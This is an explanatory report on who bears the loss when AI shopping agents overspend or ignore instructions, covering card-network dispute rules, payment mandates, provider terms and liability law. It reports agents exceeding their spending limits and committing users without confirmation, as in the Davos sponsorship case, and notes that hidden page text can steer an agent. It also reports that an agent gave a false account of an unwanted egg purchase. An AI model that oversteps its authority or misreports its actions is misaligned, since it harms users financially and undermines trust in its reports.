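The network takes the money from the hotel's acquirer, which takes it from the hotel and usually adds a fee. The hotel can accept the loss or send evidence within 30 days on Visa or 45 on Mastercard. It answers a fraud claim by showing that the cardholder took part in the purchase, and a consumer dispute by showing that it described the room accurately and provided what it promised. If the evidence doesn't satisfy the issuer, the two banks can ask the network to decide. A hotel that wins gets its $1,900 back, and the issuer normally withdraws the provisional credit. If the hotel loses and has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss.

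Merchants usually fight fraud claims with the buyer's IP address, device and browsing history. When an agent buys, these records often describe the agent provider's servers instead. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 procedure lets a merchant answer a fraud claim by matching details such as the IP address and device to the customer's earlier undisputed orders. If thousands of people's agents run on the same servers, such a match is poor evidence of who placed the order.

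Even a merchant with good evidence may prefer to refund the customer, because the networks penalise merchants with too many disputes. In the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, a merchant reaches Visa's threshold when its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and equal 1.5% of its online sales. A large booking site could reach that number, but an independent hotel never would. Chargeflow gives an invented example in which customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agents' orders.

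### How authentication moves fraud losses to the issuer

When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant normally bears the loss. The merchant can shift that loss to the bank that issued the card by having the bank check the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, the card industry's standard system for this. The bank receives up to 150 pieces of data about the buyer's device, location and behaviour. If the data look normal, it lets the purchase through, and otherwise it asks for a code or a fingerprint. If the buyer passes but turns out to be a thief, the bank generally can't recover the money from the merchant. This rule, known as the liability shift, gives banks a reason to check properly.

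AI agents tend to fail these checks. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent runs in a data centre and shows no typing or screen activity, so the issuer asks for a code the agent can't receive. The agent usually can't rely on an earlier authentication either. A gym can charge a stored card by referring to the member's first authenticated payment, but an agent that has just chosen a hotel may have no earlier payment there to refer to.

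The card networks authenticate the user when the user gives the instruction, and issue a token that the agent uses to pay. In July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 issuers and four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. Visa secured each purchase with a passkey, a login key on the user's device, and linked the purchase to the user's explicit instruction. Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk on such payments, under the rules that already covered authenticated tokens. Suresh adds that no liability shift specific to agents exists yet.

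The liability shift covers a thief who takes over someone's agent account, but not a genuine agent that chooses badly. Authentication establishes that the right person gave the agent permission to pay. A user who complains about the $1,900 room is objecting to what the agent did afterwards, which neither the issuer nor the hotel could see. The complaint is therefore a consumer dispute, where the merchant can still bear the loss however well the issuer checked the user's identity.

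The merchant's risk of losing a dispute remains uncertain. Chargeflow expects the merchant to lose a consumer dispute unless it can show that the order matched both the listing and the user's instruction. The hotel can easily show that the order matched the listing, but it may never have seen the instruction. Chargeflow sells dispute software, so it has some reason to stress the danger. Suresh thinks that merchants can often win when a customer merely dislikes what the agent bought, but that fighting each case has its own cost.

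The liability shift also gives the issuer good reason to reclassify a fraud claim as a consumer dispute or reject it, because the issuer now pays for the refund itself instead of passing the loss to the hotel. The user may do better by saying "I never authorised this" than by explaining honestly that the agent ignored a limit. Suresh warns merchants to expect false claims that an agent "went rogue", and without a record of the instruction they will struggle to tell false claims from true ones.

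### Visa's rules on agentic payments

Visa released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The requirements are in section 4.1.23 of the rulebook's 24 October edition, which Chargeflow sets out rule by rule.

Most of the rules apply to the provider, which must register with Visa. Before it stores a card or acts on an instruction, it must obtain the cardholder's consent and check the cardholder's identity. Each instruction must have an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and must pay with the token issued for it. An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment. Repeat orders need the cardholder's consent and continue until the cardholder changes or cancels them or the consent expires.

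As TinyFish quotes it, Rule 4.1.23.10 then makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The provider in the hotel example has broken Visa's rules, because its agent spent more than the cardholder's criteria allowed. Read literally, though, the rule still makes the cardholder responsible for the $1,900. Visa can remove the provider from its programme, but that doesn't compensate the cardholder.

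One could read the rules more narrowly and argue that the cardholder is responsible only for purchases that meet their criteria, since the rules allow the agent to act only within those criteria. The phrase "any action" makes this reading hard to defend. Chargeflow notes that Visa has set no special procedure for disputes over agents and has not explained how much weight an issuer should give the rule.

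The rule's effect on cardholders also depends on other documents. Visa says its rulebook governs participating banks and other financial institutions, so an ordinary cardholder is not a party to it. According to TinyFish, Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge responsibility, which would bring the rule into the user's own agreements. Even then, the rule could not remove a refund that a statute guarantees.

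A rule that makes the cardholder responsible for a registered provider's actions can still leave the loss with the issuer, the cardholder's bank. Suppose a statute obliges the issuer to refund the $1,900 as an unauthorised payment. The issuer files a fraud claim against the hotel, and the hotel replies that the order came from a registered provider, for whose actions the cardholder is responsible. If the network accepts that answer, the issuer can't recover the money. The cardholder bears the loss only where the law gives no right to a refund, as may happen with an American debit card if the cardholder "furnished" the means to pay.

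The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a merchant can't investigate every instruction behind an agent's order. It would be fairer if it also required a provider that exceeded the cardholder's limits to reimburse whoever bore the loss. Chargeflow found no card-network rule that makes the provider pay. Goodwin notes that following the network's rules probably protects a provider from network fines but doesn't prevent customers from suing it.

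### Checking the limit before the payment

Visa also tries to prevent such payments. It says its service for agents compares the provider's request for payment credentials with the instruction the user authenticated, and then compares the merchant's charge with that request. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes but won't spend more than $100.

If the user in the hotel example had registered the $600 cap, these comparisons should stop the booking. A request for credentials to spend $1,900 would not match the instruction. If the provider requested $600 and the hotel charged $1,900, the charge would not match the request. But if the user typed the cap into a chat and the provider passed on only a general permission to pay for travel, Visa would have no cap to compare with the price.

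A requirement that a room be refundable is harder to enforce. An ordinary request to charge a card includes the merchant and the amount but not the cancellation terms, so a non-refundable room at $590 would probably pass even if the user had asked for a refundable one. To catch the mismatch, the network would need the order details in a standard form.

PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports a Visa executive's assurance that people who pay through an agent keep all the usual protections of their card. That may be true for theft, but it is hard to reconcile with rule 4.1.23.10 when the agent makes a mistake, because the rule treats the cardholder as having made the payment.

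### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard's public rules on processing payments don't mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons. The company instead runs a product programme called Agent Pay. American Banker's *US card networks accelerate bets on agentic AI* reports that Mastercard has supported it in Australia, the United States, India and other markets. Each registered agent gets its own tokens, and before the sale Mastercard records what the buyer means to buy. Merchants can recognise registered agents from signed web requests, without writing new code.

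These measures resemble Visa's, but Mastercard has published no equivalent of rule 4.1.23.10. The user in the hotel example can therefore argue about authority under the ordinary categories, and the hotel can't respond by citing an express rule that the agent's act counts as the cardholder's. Both sides have more room to argue, but neither can predict the result.

### The American Express guarantee

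On 14 April 2026, American Express announced a different approach, a planned Agent Purchase Protection under which it would bear the cost when a registered agent departs from the cardholder's instruction. *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to US credit cards issued by American Express. The agent's provider must register the agent and connect it to the company's software for agentic payments. The agent must also send American Express a "purchase intent", a record, authenticated by the cardholder, of what they wanted.

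An eligible error is a purchase that deviates from that record. The cardholder must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and any other reasonable charges the error directly caused. The cardholder can still use the ordinary dispute process.

If the registered intent was "a refundable room for at most $600", the $1,900 booking is an error. The user would ask the hotel to cancel, and if the hotel refused, American Express would refund the full $1,900, not just the $1,300 above the cap. It might also refund a booking fee or currency charge. The terms don't specify what happens if the user stays in the room anyway, but they require the user to attempt a return, which suggests that American Express doesn't intend to refund a room the user has used.

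The guarantee covers much less when the record is wrong or incomplete. If the user typed $6,000 by mistake and authenticated it, a $1,900 room is within the recorded intent. A non-refundable room at $590 is also within it if the user never mentioned refunds. American Express may also reject claims where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It has promised to cover purchases that fall outside the user's recorded instructions, but not most poor purchases that fall within them. This limit is sensible for a company that has to process claims cheaply, although the excluded purchases may be the ones agents get wrong most often.

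When American Express published these terms, it said it would offer the guarantee "in the future" and would release full terms and a list of registered agents later. It was also still developing the technical specifications for registering agents. Chargeflow's survey in November 2026 still relied on the April announcement and found no detailed account of who bears the loss. A cardholder shouldn't count on the protection before seeing the final terms and finding the agent on the list.

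It is also unclear whether American Express would absorb the loss or pass it on. Suresh and Chargeflow both note that the announcement covers cardholders but doesn't specify what happens to merchants. American Express could bear the cost itself, charge the merchant, or make the provider agree to repay it as a condition of registering the agent. Chargeflow points out that American Express can set such terms more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it doesn't need thousands of issuing banks to agree.

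| | Visa | Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Section 4.1.23 of the rulebook | A product programme, with no agent terms in the public processing rules | Summary of a planned guarantee |
| Record of the instruction | Criteria and an expiry date | Purchase intent, recorded before the sale | Purchase intent, authenticated by the cardholder |
| Responsibility for the agent's error | The cardholder | No published rule | American Express, for eligible claims |
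| The $1,900 room | Visa should block it if the user registered the cap; otherwise the cardholder answers for it | Depends on the ordinary dispute categories | Full refund if the guarantee applies |
| "A really nice hotel" | The cardholder answers for it | Depends on the ordinary dispute categories | American Express may refuse the claim |

None of this helps if the agent doesn't pay by card. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. The payment settles at once, and the user has no right to a chargeback. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or undo a transfer, but they usually do so only when a court or government agency asks. A provider that chooses how its agent pays can therefore decide whether the user has any way to dispute the payment.

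### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Applying any of these rules requires knowing what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to make the record of that request trustworthy through signed mandates. The protocol was announced in September 2025 and is now developed with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

In the original design, the user signs an intent mandate when handing the task to the agent. It can set a price limit, the permitted merchants, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires. It also contains a plain-language description of the task, which the agent writes and the user confirms. Once the agent finds something to buy, the merchant signs a cart listing the goods and the price. The user also signs the cart if still present; otherwise, the agent relies on the intent mandate. Chargeflow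 describes the current version slightly differently, with a checkout mandate that records the purchase details and the user's consent, and a payment mandate that approves a specific amount.

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The user's device keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later changes $600 to $1,900, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone used the user's key to approve this text and that nobody has altered it since.

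A user's signature on a mandate doesn't prove that the user read the text or that the agent described the task correctly. Someone who asks for "somewhere near the conference" might sign a mandate that allows any hotel in the city, without noticing the difference. If the agent can use the key without the user's fingerprint, the signature doesn't even prove that the user took part. A signed mandate also doesn't show that the eventual purchase complied with it, so somebody has to compare the two.

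The user's mandate has a limit of $600 and requires a refundable booking, but the hotel's cart contains a non-refundable room at $1,900. If the hotel or a payment company compares the mandate with the cart before the charge, it can refuse the booking. This works even if hidden text on the hotel's page instructed the agent to take the most expensive room, because that text can't change a mandate the user has already signed. The hidden text could still push the agent towards a bad room that costs less than $600.

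If nobody compares the booking with the mandate until the user complains, the mandate still proves that the agent exceeded its instruction. Who pays then depends on the card. Under Visa's rule, read literally, the cardholder must still pay for the booking despite this proof. Under the American Express guarantee, the same mandate could support a full refund, provided American Express had received it as an authenticated intent.

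If the user signed the final cart, the hotel can argue that the user agreed to the higher price, because that signature is newer and more specific than the $600 limit. If the cart omitted the cancellation terms, the user can still say they never agreed to them.

Suppose the instruction was "find me a nice hotel". The protocol can preserve these words exactly, but no software can compare "nice" with a booking the way it can compare two prices. The user might complain about a worn carpet or a noisy street, and the provider could answer that guests had rated the hotel 4.6 out of 5. The signature would be valid whoever was right. American Express would have grounds to refuse the claim, and Visa's rule would leave the user responsible.

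The provider could improve on this by turning "nice" into testable conditions before the user signs. It might propose a hotel with at least four stars, a guest rating above 4.5 and a price below $600. The user would have a good claim if the agent booked a three-star hotel. But these conditions leave out the hotel's surroundings, so a four-star hotel beside a building site could satisfy the mandate, and the provider could cite the user's signature against a complaint.

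In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger never said that the connection had to be possible, because nobody would think to say that. To decide the dispute fairly, someone would have to read that condition into the mandate, which a signature check can't do.

Other protocols restrict the payment but record little about what the user wanted. OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, use a token that works only at one merchant and for one cart total. The token stops the hotel from charging $2,500 for a $1,900 booking, but it can't stop the agent from choosing the $1,900 room, because the total comes from the cart the agent filled. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft in September 2026 for a shared service that would store what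 the consumer approved. Chargeflow reports that the draft doesn't address disputes or liability.

### The five records and who holds them

A mandate provides only part of the evidence a dispute may require. The table lists the five records that FBT Gibbons considers decisive and who probably holds each one.

| Record | What it should show | Who probably holds it | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
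| The user's instruction | The exact request, linked to this purchase | The provider, and perhaps the user's chat history | "Refundable, at most $600" |
| Permissions at the time | The limits and approval settings in force when the agent paid | The provider, and the network if the user registered limits there | Standing permission to pay for travel |
| The agent's decision path | What the agent did, and why it rejected the alternatives | The provider | Whether it saw a cheaper refundable room |
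| The merchant's terms at the time | The terms shown, when, and to whom | The merchant, and perhaps the provider | A non-refundable rate of $1,900 |
| The payment authorisation | The token, the amount and the basis for approval | The issuer, acquirer and network | A valid token and a charge of $1,900 |

The time of each record matters. If a user changed a limit after the purchase, the current settings cannot settle the dispute. Nor can a hotel's current web page if the hotel has rewritten its cancellation terms since the agent read them, or a mandate that the user replaced before the agent paid.

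Not every dispute needs all five. For the $1,900 room, the instruction and the order are enough. The decision path matters more when a user complains about a poor in-scope purchase or suspects that a website deceived the agent. In those cases the provider should produce a log made at the time rather than ask the agent afterwards, because the agent's account may be false. The agent that bought the 72 unwanted eggs, for example, at first gave a false explanation.

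The chargeback process makes poor use of these records. TinyFish points out that the networks' public guides have no field for the contents of a mandate, no category of evidence for how an agent interpreted a limit, and no standard for submitting its decision log. The provider holds most of the relevant evidence but is not a party to the chargeback. If it has kept no usable log, the user or the hotel may lose the dispute for lack of proof, while the provider bears no loss in the chargeback.

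Visa's 120-day retention period for order confirmations is also too short to cover every dispute. If the user complains on day 120 and the hotel takes its full 30 days to respond, the hotel may need the confirmation on day 150. For a room booked six months ahead, the confirmation could be deleted before the guest arrives. A confirmation also records only what the agent bought, so the user needs the instruction given to the agent as well. A network that wants to resolve these disputes fairly should require providers to keep that instruction for as long as anyone can bring or contest a chargeback.

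## The user's claim against the company that runs the agent

The user can't recover money from the provider through a chargeback, even though the provider's software exceeded the price cap. The user has to bring a separate claim against the provider.

Goodwin considers the law between users and banks largely settled and calls the claim against the provider "where the real risk lives". No American payment statute directly covers this claim, although section 1005.14 of Regulation E could require some providers to give refunds as a bank must. Courts therefore have to apply general law case by case. Goodwin expects the result to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

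On that analysis, the $1,900 room is one of the easier cases. When a user picks preferences from a menu, Goodwin expects the agent to follow them unless the system malfunctions, and an agent that pays three times the cap has malfunctioned. The firm worries more about details nobody mentioned, such as whether the agent may accept a final sale. But even a user who can easily show that the agent failed may recover very little because of the terms they accepted at signup.

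### What OpenAI's terms promise

OpenAI updated its terms on 13 November 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people who use its Dots agents are "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". They must give suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment company. The section on agents contains no promise of a refund when an agent makes a mistake. Anyone who pays through the Wallet also accepts separate Wallet terms, which could expand or reduce the user's rights.

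According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), merchants keep control of returns, and users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. That doesn't help with the $1,900 room, which has no defect. OpenAI would refer the user to the bank, the bank might treat the payment as authorised, and the hotel would rely on its cancellation terms.

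Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* similarly make the customer responsible for "the purchases you make", and the merchant responsible for quality, returns and refunds. A user could argue that a purchase the agent made against instructions is not one "you make", but that would at most free the user from responsibility for it, without obliging Stripe to pay.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users in the United States, limit how much a user can recover. OpenAI provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be error-free. It excludes indirect and consequential losses, and caps its total liability at $100 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

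| Subscription | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Most the user can recover | Part of the $1,900 left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, first month | $20 | $100 | $1,800 |
| $20 a month, full year | $240 | $240 | $1,660 |
| $100 a month, first three months | $300 | $300 | $1,600 |
| $100 a month, full year | $1,200 | $1,200 | $700 |

Even a user who has paid $100 a month for a year can't recover the full $1,300 by which the agent exceeded the cap. OpenAI might also argue that the price of the room is a consequential loss, for which it would owe nothing. The user can make a good case that the overspending is a direct result of the agent's failure, because the agent's job was to spend money.

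The user must also identify a promise that the provider broke. An instruction typed into a chat is a weak basis for a claim, since the terms warn that the software makes mistakes. A setting labelled "maximum per booking" is a much stronger one, because a court could treat it as a promise that the software will apply the limit. Advertising might help too. OpenAI said in its launch statement that the Wallet requires a security check for every purchase. If an agent paid $1,900 without one, the user could argue that the service was not what OpenAI had described. OpenAI could reply that its written terms are the whole agreement, and the user would then need a claim under misleading advertising laws.

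### When a court can ignore the terms

California law governs OpenAI's American terms. A California court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, which requires some unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in the term itself. More of one kind of unfairness can make up for less of the other. A subscriber who had to accept standard terms or go without the service can show some of the first kind. To show the second, the user would argue that a $100 cap is absurdly low for a product that can spend thousands of dollars of a customer's money. OpenAI would answer that a company charging $20 a month can't guarantee everything its customers buy. Courts often accept such answers, so the user can't count on escaping the cap.

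A liability cap gives the company less protection if its wrongdoing was deliberate. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a company from using a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars clauses that limit damages for wilful injury, but that companies may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A software fault that lets an agent ignore a price limit is probably an ordinary breach. The user would need evidence of something worse, such as that the company knew its agent regularly exceeded price limits but advertised that it obeyed them.

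Consumers in Britain have stronger rights. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. The company can limit compensation, but not to less than the customer paid for the service, and the limit must also be fair. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A cap equal to the subscription fee might meet the minimum and still be unfair, because the fee is unrelated to how much the agent can spend.

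The EU applies the same fairness test to terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. Its rules on digital services also entitle consumers to a service that matches its description. If the service doesn't match, they can demand a correction, a lower price or an end to the contract. A user could get the subscription fee back this way, but whether the provider must also pay for the room depends on national law. OpenAI has separate terms for residents of Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

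### Why court rulings may be slow to come

OpenAI's American users agree to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They also give up the right to join a class action. The terms still allow individual claims in small claims court, and California's small claims courts accept claims by individuals of up to $12,500. Small claims court is probably the best option for a user who has lost $1,900, because it is cheap and doesn't require a lawyer.

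Small claims judgments and arbitration awards will do little to clarify the law, because other courts don't have to follow them and arbitration is usually private. Thousands of users could bring claims over agents that didn't follow instructions without producing a ruling that later users could rely on.

### Treating the provider as the user's agent

The user would have a better claim if a court treated the provider itself as the user's agent in the legal sense. The provider is a company, so it can owe duties that software can't, including the duty under section 8.09 of the Restatement to stay within its authority.

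A discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software, gives this argument some support. PYMNTS reports that a court allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it, so that Workday could be directly liable. But the court decided only that the case could continue, and the claimants were job applicants, not customers complaining that the software hadn't followed their instructions.

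OpenAI's terms help the user a little, since they describe Dots as acting "on your behalf", much as a lawyer would describe an agent. OpenAI would say that it supplies a tool and the user decides how to use it. Under the Restatement, the parties' own label isn't decisive, so a court would have to look at how the service works and how much control the user has over it.

This route could also help with some poor purchases that stay within the user's stated limits. An agent owes its principal loyalty as well as obedience. Suppose a hotel secretly paid the provider to favour its rooms, and the software therefore booked the non-refundable room at $590 instead of the refundable one at $595. The software kept to every stated limit, but if the provider owed the user loyalty, it broke that duty. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that fees or advertising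 could later create a conflict of interest that users can't see.

### Negligence and the economic loss rule

The user might instead claim that the provider was negligent, because a careful company would have checked the price against the cap. This claim doesn't depend on any promise in the contract.

In most American states, the economic loss rule will probably defeat a negligence claim. Under this rule, a person generally can't recover for negligence if they have lost only money, without any injury or property damage. The rule would not prevent a claim for the damage if an agent's carelessness led to a fire in the user's kitchen, but a user with an expensive hotel booking has lost only money.

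Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, one careless act can cost many people money, and courts hesitate to expose anyone to unlimited claims. Second, people who have a contract can decide in it who bears which financial risks, and a negligence claim would let one of them change what they agreed. The California Supreme Court relied on the second reason in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), when it rejected a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify a loan.

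Neither reason is very convincing in the hotel example, because the provider's liability would be limited to the money its agent misspent, and the user never negotiated the terms. The economic loss rule can be harsh here because it leaves the user with a contract claim that may be capped at $100.

There are exceptions. California sometimes allows a negligence claim for lost money when the two sides have a special relationship, but *Sheen* makes that exception hard to use where a contract already covers the matter. Courts are more willing to consider claims over false information that a business carelessly supplied for someone's guidance. Suppose the agent reports that the $1,900 room is refundable until Friday, when the deadline is really Wednesday, and the user relies on this, cancels on Thursday and loses the money. The provider would answer that the reliance was unreasonable because its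 terms warned users not to treat the software as their only source of facts. That defense is awkward because the provider sells the agent to save users the trouble of checking.

### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way for courts to divide responsibility for harm that agents cause, and applies it to a real case that resembles the hotel example. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent made a deal with a Swiss businessman that committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

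Yao would have a court use the agent's log to examine the step that caused the harm. The court would determine whether the user set an overall goal, whether a chain of ordinary steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether that step fell within the permissions the user had granted, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking, such as by making an irreversible or legally significant commitment.

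Yao would hold the developer strictly liable if the agent abandons the user's goal for another, as an employee might leave work to pursue business of their own. The sponsorship, however, was a bad way of pursuing the goal Heyneman had set, so Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the means. A client who doesn't control a contractor's methods is generally not liable for harm the contractor causes. On this view, a general request for meetings didn't authorise a five-figure payment, and the company that let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step may be liable. Heyneman might bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

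The same analysis favours the user in the hotel example. Booking a room served the user's goal, but the $1,900 booking exceeded the agent's permissions, was hard to reverse and went ahead without confirmation. The user's case is stronger than Heyneman's because the user had stated a spending cap.

The comparison with contractors has a weakness, however, because courts use the control test mainly to decide whether a client must compensate strangers whom a contractor has injured. If the Davos organisers had sued for the sponsorship fee, they would have relied on a contract, and the court would have asked whether the agent had authority to make it, which the control test doesn't determine. The test also doesn't remove the economic loss rule, which would be a problem for Heyneman too, since he lost only money.

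Yao's proposed standard of care for developers may be more useful than the analogy. Agents would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it, disclose uncertainty, and check periodically that they were still pursuing the user's goal. The standard would also help users a great deal by requiring the company that controls the logging to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and by letting a court hold missing records against that company.

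The standard could also cover the non-refundable room at $590. If "irreversible" includes any booking the user can't cancel, the agent should have asked first, even though the user never mentioned refunds. But it would then also have to ask about concert tickets, cheap flights and most sale items. Goodwin similarly argues that showing users the merchant's terms before each purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

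### Product liability in the European Union

Under strict product liability, the user wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. The EU's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, and they can't use their terms to exclude or limit that liability. The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new version into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

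The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. Both rules would be useful in a dispute where the provider holds the instruction and the agent's log.

But the user in the hotel example can't claim under the directive. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The user lost $1,900, but nothing they own was damaged. According to the preamble, pure economic loss alone should not create liability under the directive.

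The directive therefore lets a user claim the cost of restoring family photos that an agent corrupts while looking for a hotel, but gives the user no claim if the agent empties their bank account on hotel rooms. The drafters left claims for lost money to contract law and national rules on fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI caused the harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

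American product liability law has much the same gap. PYMNTS describes possible claims that an agent had a defective design, lacked safeguards or came without adequate warnings. The economic loss rule generally applies to these claims too, so they help users who suffer injury or property damage more than users who overpay for a room.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. As Yao explains, it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself. A provider therefore can't avoid liability merely by arguing that the agent chose the $1,900 room and nobody at the company did.

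The statute doesn't give the user a new claim. The user still has to prove a broken promise or some other wrong, and deal with the liability cap and the economic loss rule. The provider can still dispute what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable and whether the user was partly to blame, for instance for switching off a spending alert.

AB 316 can also limit the user's defences, because the user "used" the AI system. If the hotel sued over the booking and the statute applied, the user couldn't defend the case just by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The user could still argue that the agent had no authority to book the room, because that defence concerns the user's instruction.

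### Enforcement by the states

State officials can act where individual claims are too small to be worth bringing. An arbitration clause between a provider and its customers doesn't bind these officials, who can seek refunds for many people at once. According to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), state attorneys general already use older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products.

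New York may be the state to watch. In June 2026 Kaitlin Asrow, who heads its Department of Financial Services, indicated that the department was working out how its consumer protections should apply to purchases by agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to handle AI safety enforcement, digital scams and privacy threats.

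That same month, a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. Few, if any, officials have stated the user's case more clearly, but the remark was an opinion given on a panel and binds no provider. A state would need a legal basis for demanding the money. The easiest provider to pursue would be one that advertised its agent as staying within the user's budget while knowing that the agent often didn't. A provider that made no such claim and warned users plainly about errors would be harder to pursue.

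### The providers' reply

Providers can argue that the user is in charge. Under OpenAI's terms, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and must supervise it as the task requires. In ChatGPT Wallet, they also approve each purchase. A provider that had to refund every regretted purchase would attract false claims and would have to raise its prices or buy insurance.

This is a good answer to several kinds of complaint. A user who typed $6,000 instead of $600 gave the wrong instruction. A user who approved a correct total of $1,900 had an easy chance to stop the booking, even if people often approve things they shouldn't. And if the user never mentioned refunds, the provider can fairly argue that its software had no reason to treat them as important.

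The provider's answer is much weaker when the user set a clear limit and the agent paid without asking. OpenAI's terms tell users to set "clear instructions and appropriate limits". The user in the hotel example did that, and only the provider could have made the software stay within the limit. If users move to standing limits, as OpenAI expects, providers will no longer be able to point to an approval screen for each purchase, and the limit will often be the user's best evidence against them.

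## How stock exchanges cancel erroneous trades, and why Knight Capital kept its loss

American stock exchanges can quickly undo some mistaken trades. If a trade takes place at a price far enough from the market price, the exchange can declare it "clearly erroneous" and cancel it, so the buyer gets the money back and the seller gets the shares back. Nobody has to go to court or show that the other side knew about the mistake. This is a limited model for the $1,900 hotel room because the rule corrects only prices that are plainly wrong. It does almost nothing for a trader whose software buys unwanted shares at ordinary prices, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012.

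### How an exchange decides

Rule 7.10 of the *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* sets out the NYSE's procedure for cancelling erroneous trades, and other American exchanges have much the same rule. It defines a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the stock. However, the rule's numerical test measures only the price.

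Only a member firm of the exchange, usually the investor's broker, can ask for a trade to be cancelled. The firm must send a written request within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why the trade was a mistake. The exchange notifies the other side. An officer of the exchange then decides, generally within 30 minutes of the request and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day.

The officer compares the trade's price with a reference price, normally the price of the stock's last sale on any exchange before the disputed trade. The trade qualifies for cancellation if the two prices differ by at least a set percentage.

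| Situation | Regular hours | Early session |
|---|---|---|
| One stock, up to $25 a share | 10% | 20% |
| One stock, $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One stock, above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold at $40. At 8.10 a.m., before regular trading opens, a broker's software buys 1,000 shares at $46. The threshold for a $40 stock in the early session is 10%, or $4, so a purchase at $44 or more qualifies for cancellation. If the broker complains by 8.40, the officer will normally cancel the trade, returning $46,000 to the buyer and 1,000 shares to the seller. If the software had paid $43.90, the trade would stand and the buyer would have overpaid by $3,900, even if everyone agreed it was a mistake.

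The officer has some discretion when fewer than five stocks are involved, and can take news into account. If the company had announced at 8.09 that another firm was buying it for $50 a share, $46 would be a sensible price. The officer can also accept a request up to 60 minutes after the trade if the price was more than three times the threshold away from the reference price, which in this example would be above $52.

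The losing side has 30 minutes to appeal by e-mail. A panel then reviews the decision, generally on the same day. The panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a stand-in, and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the trade. A firm that appeals and loses pays $500. Either side can still take the dispute to arbitration. The exchange's own procedure is usually over within a day, whereas a Visa cardholder usually has 120 days to start a dispute.

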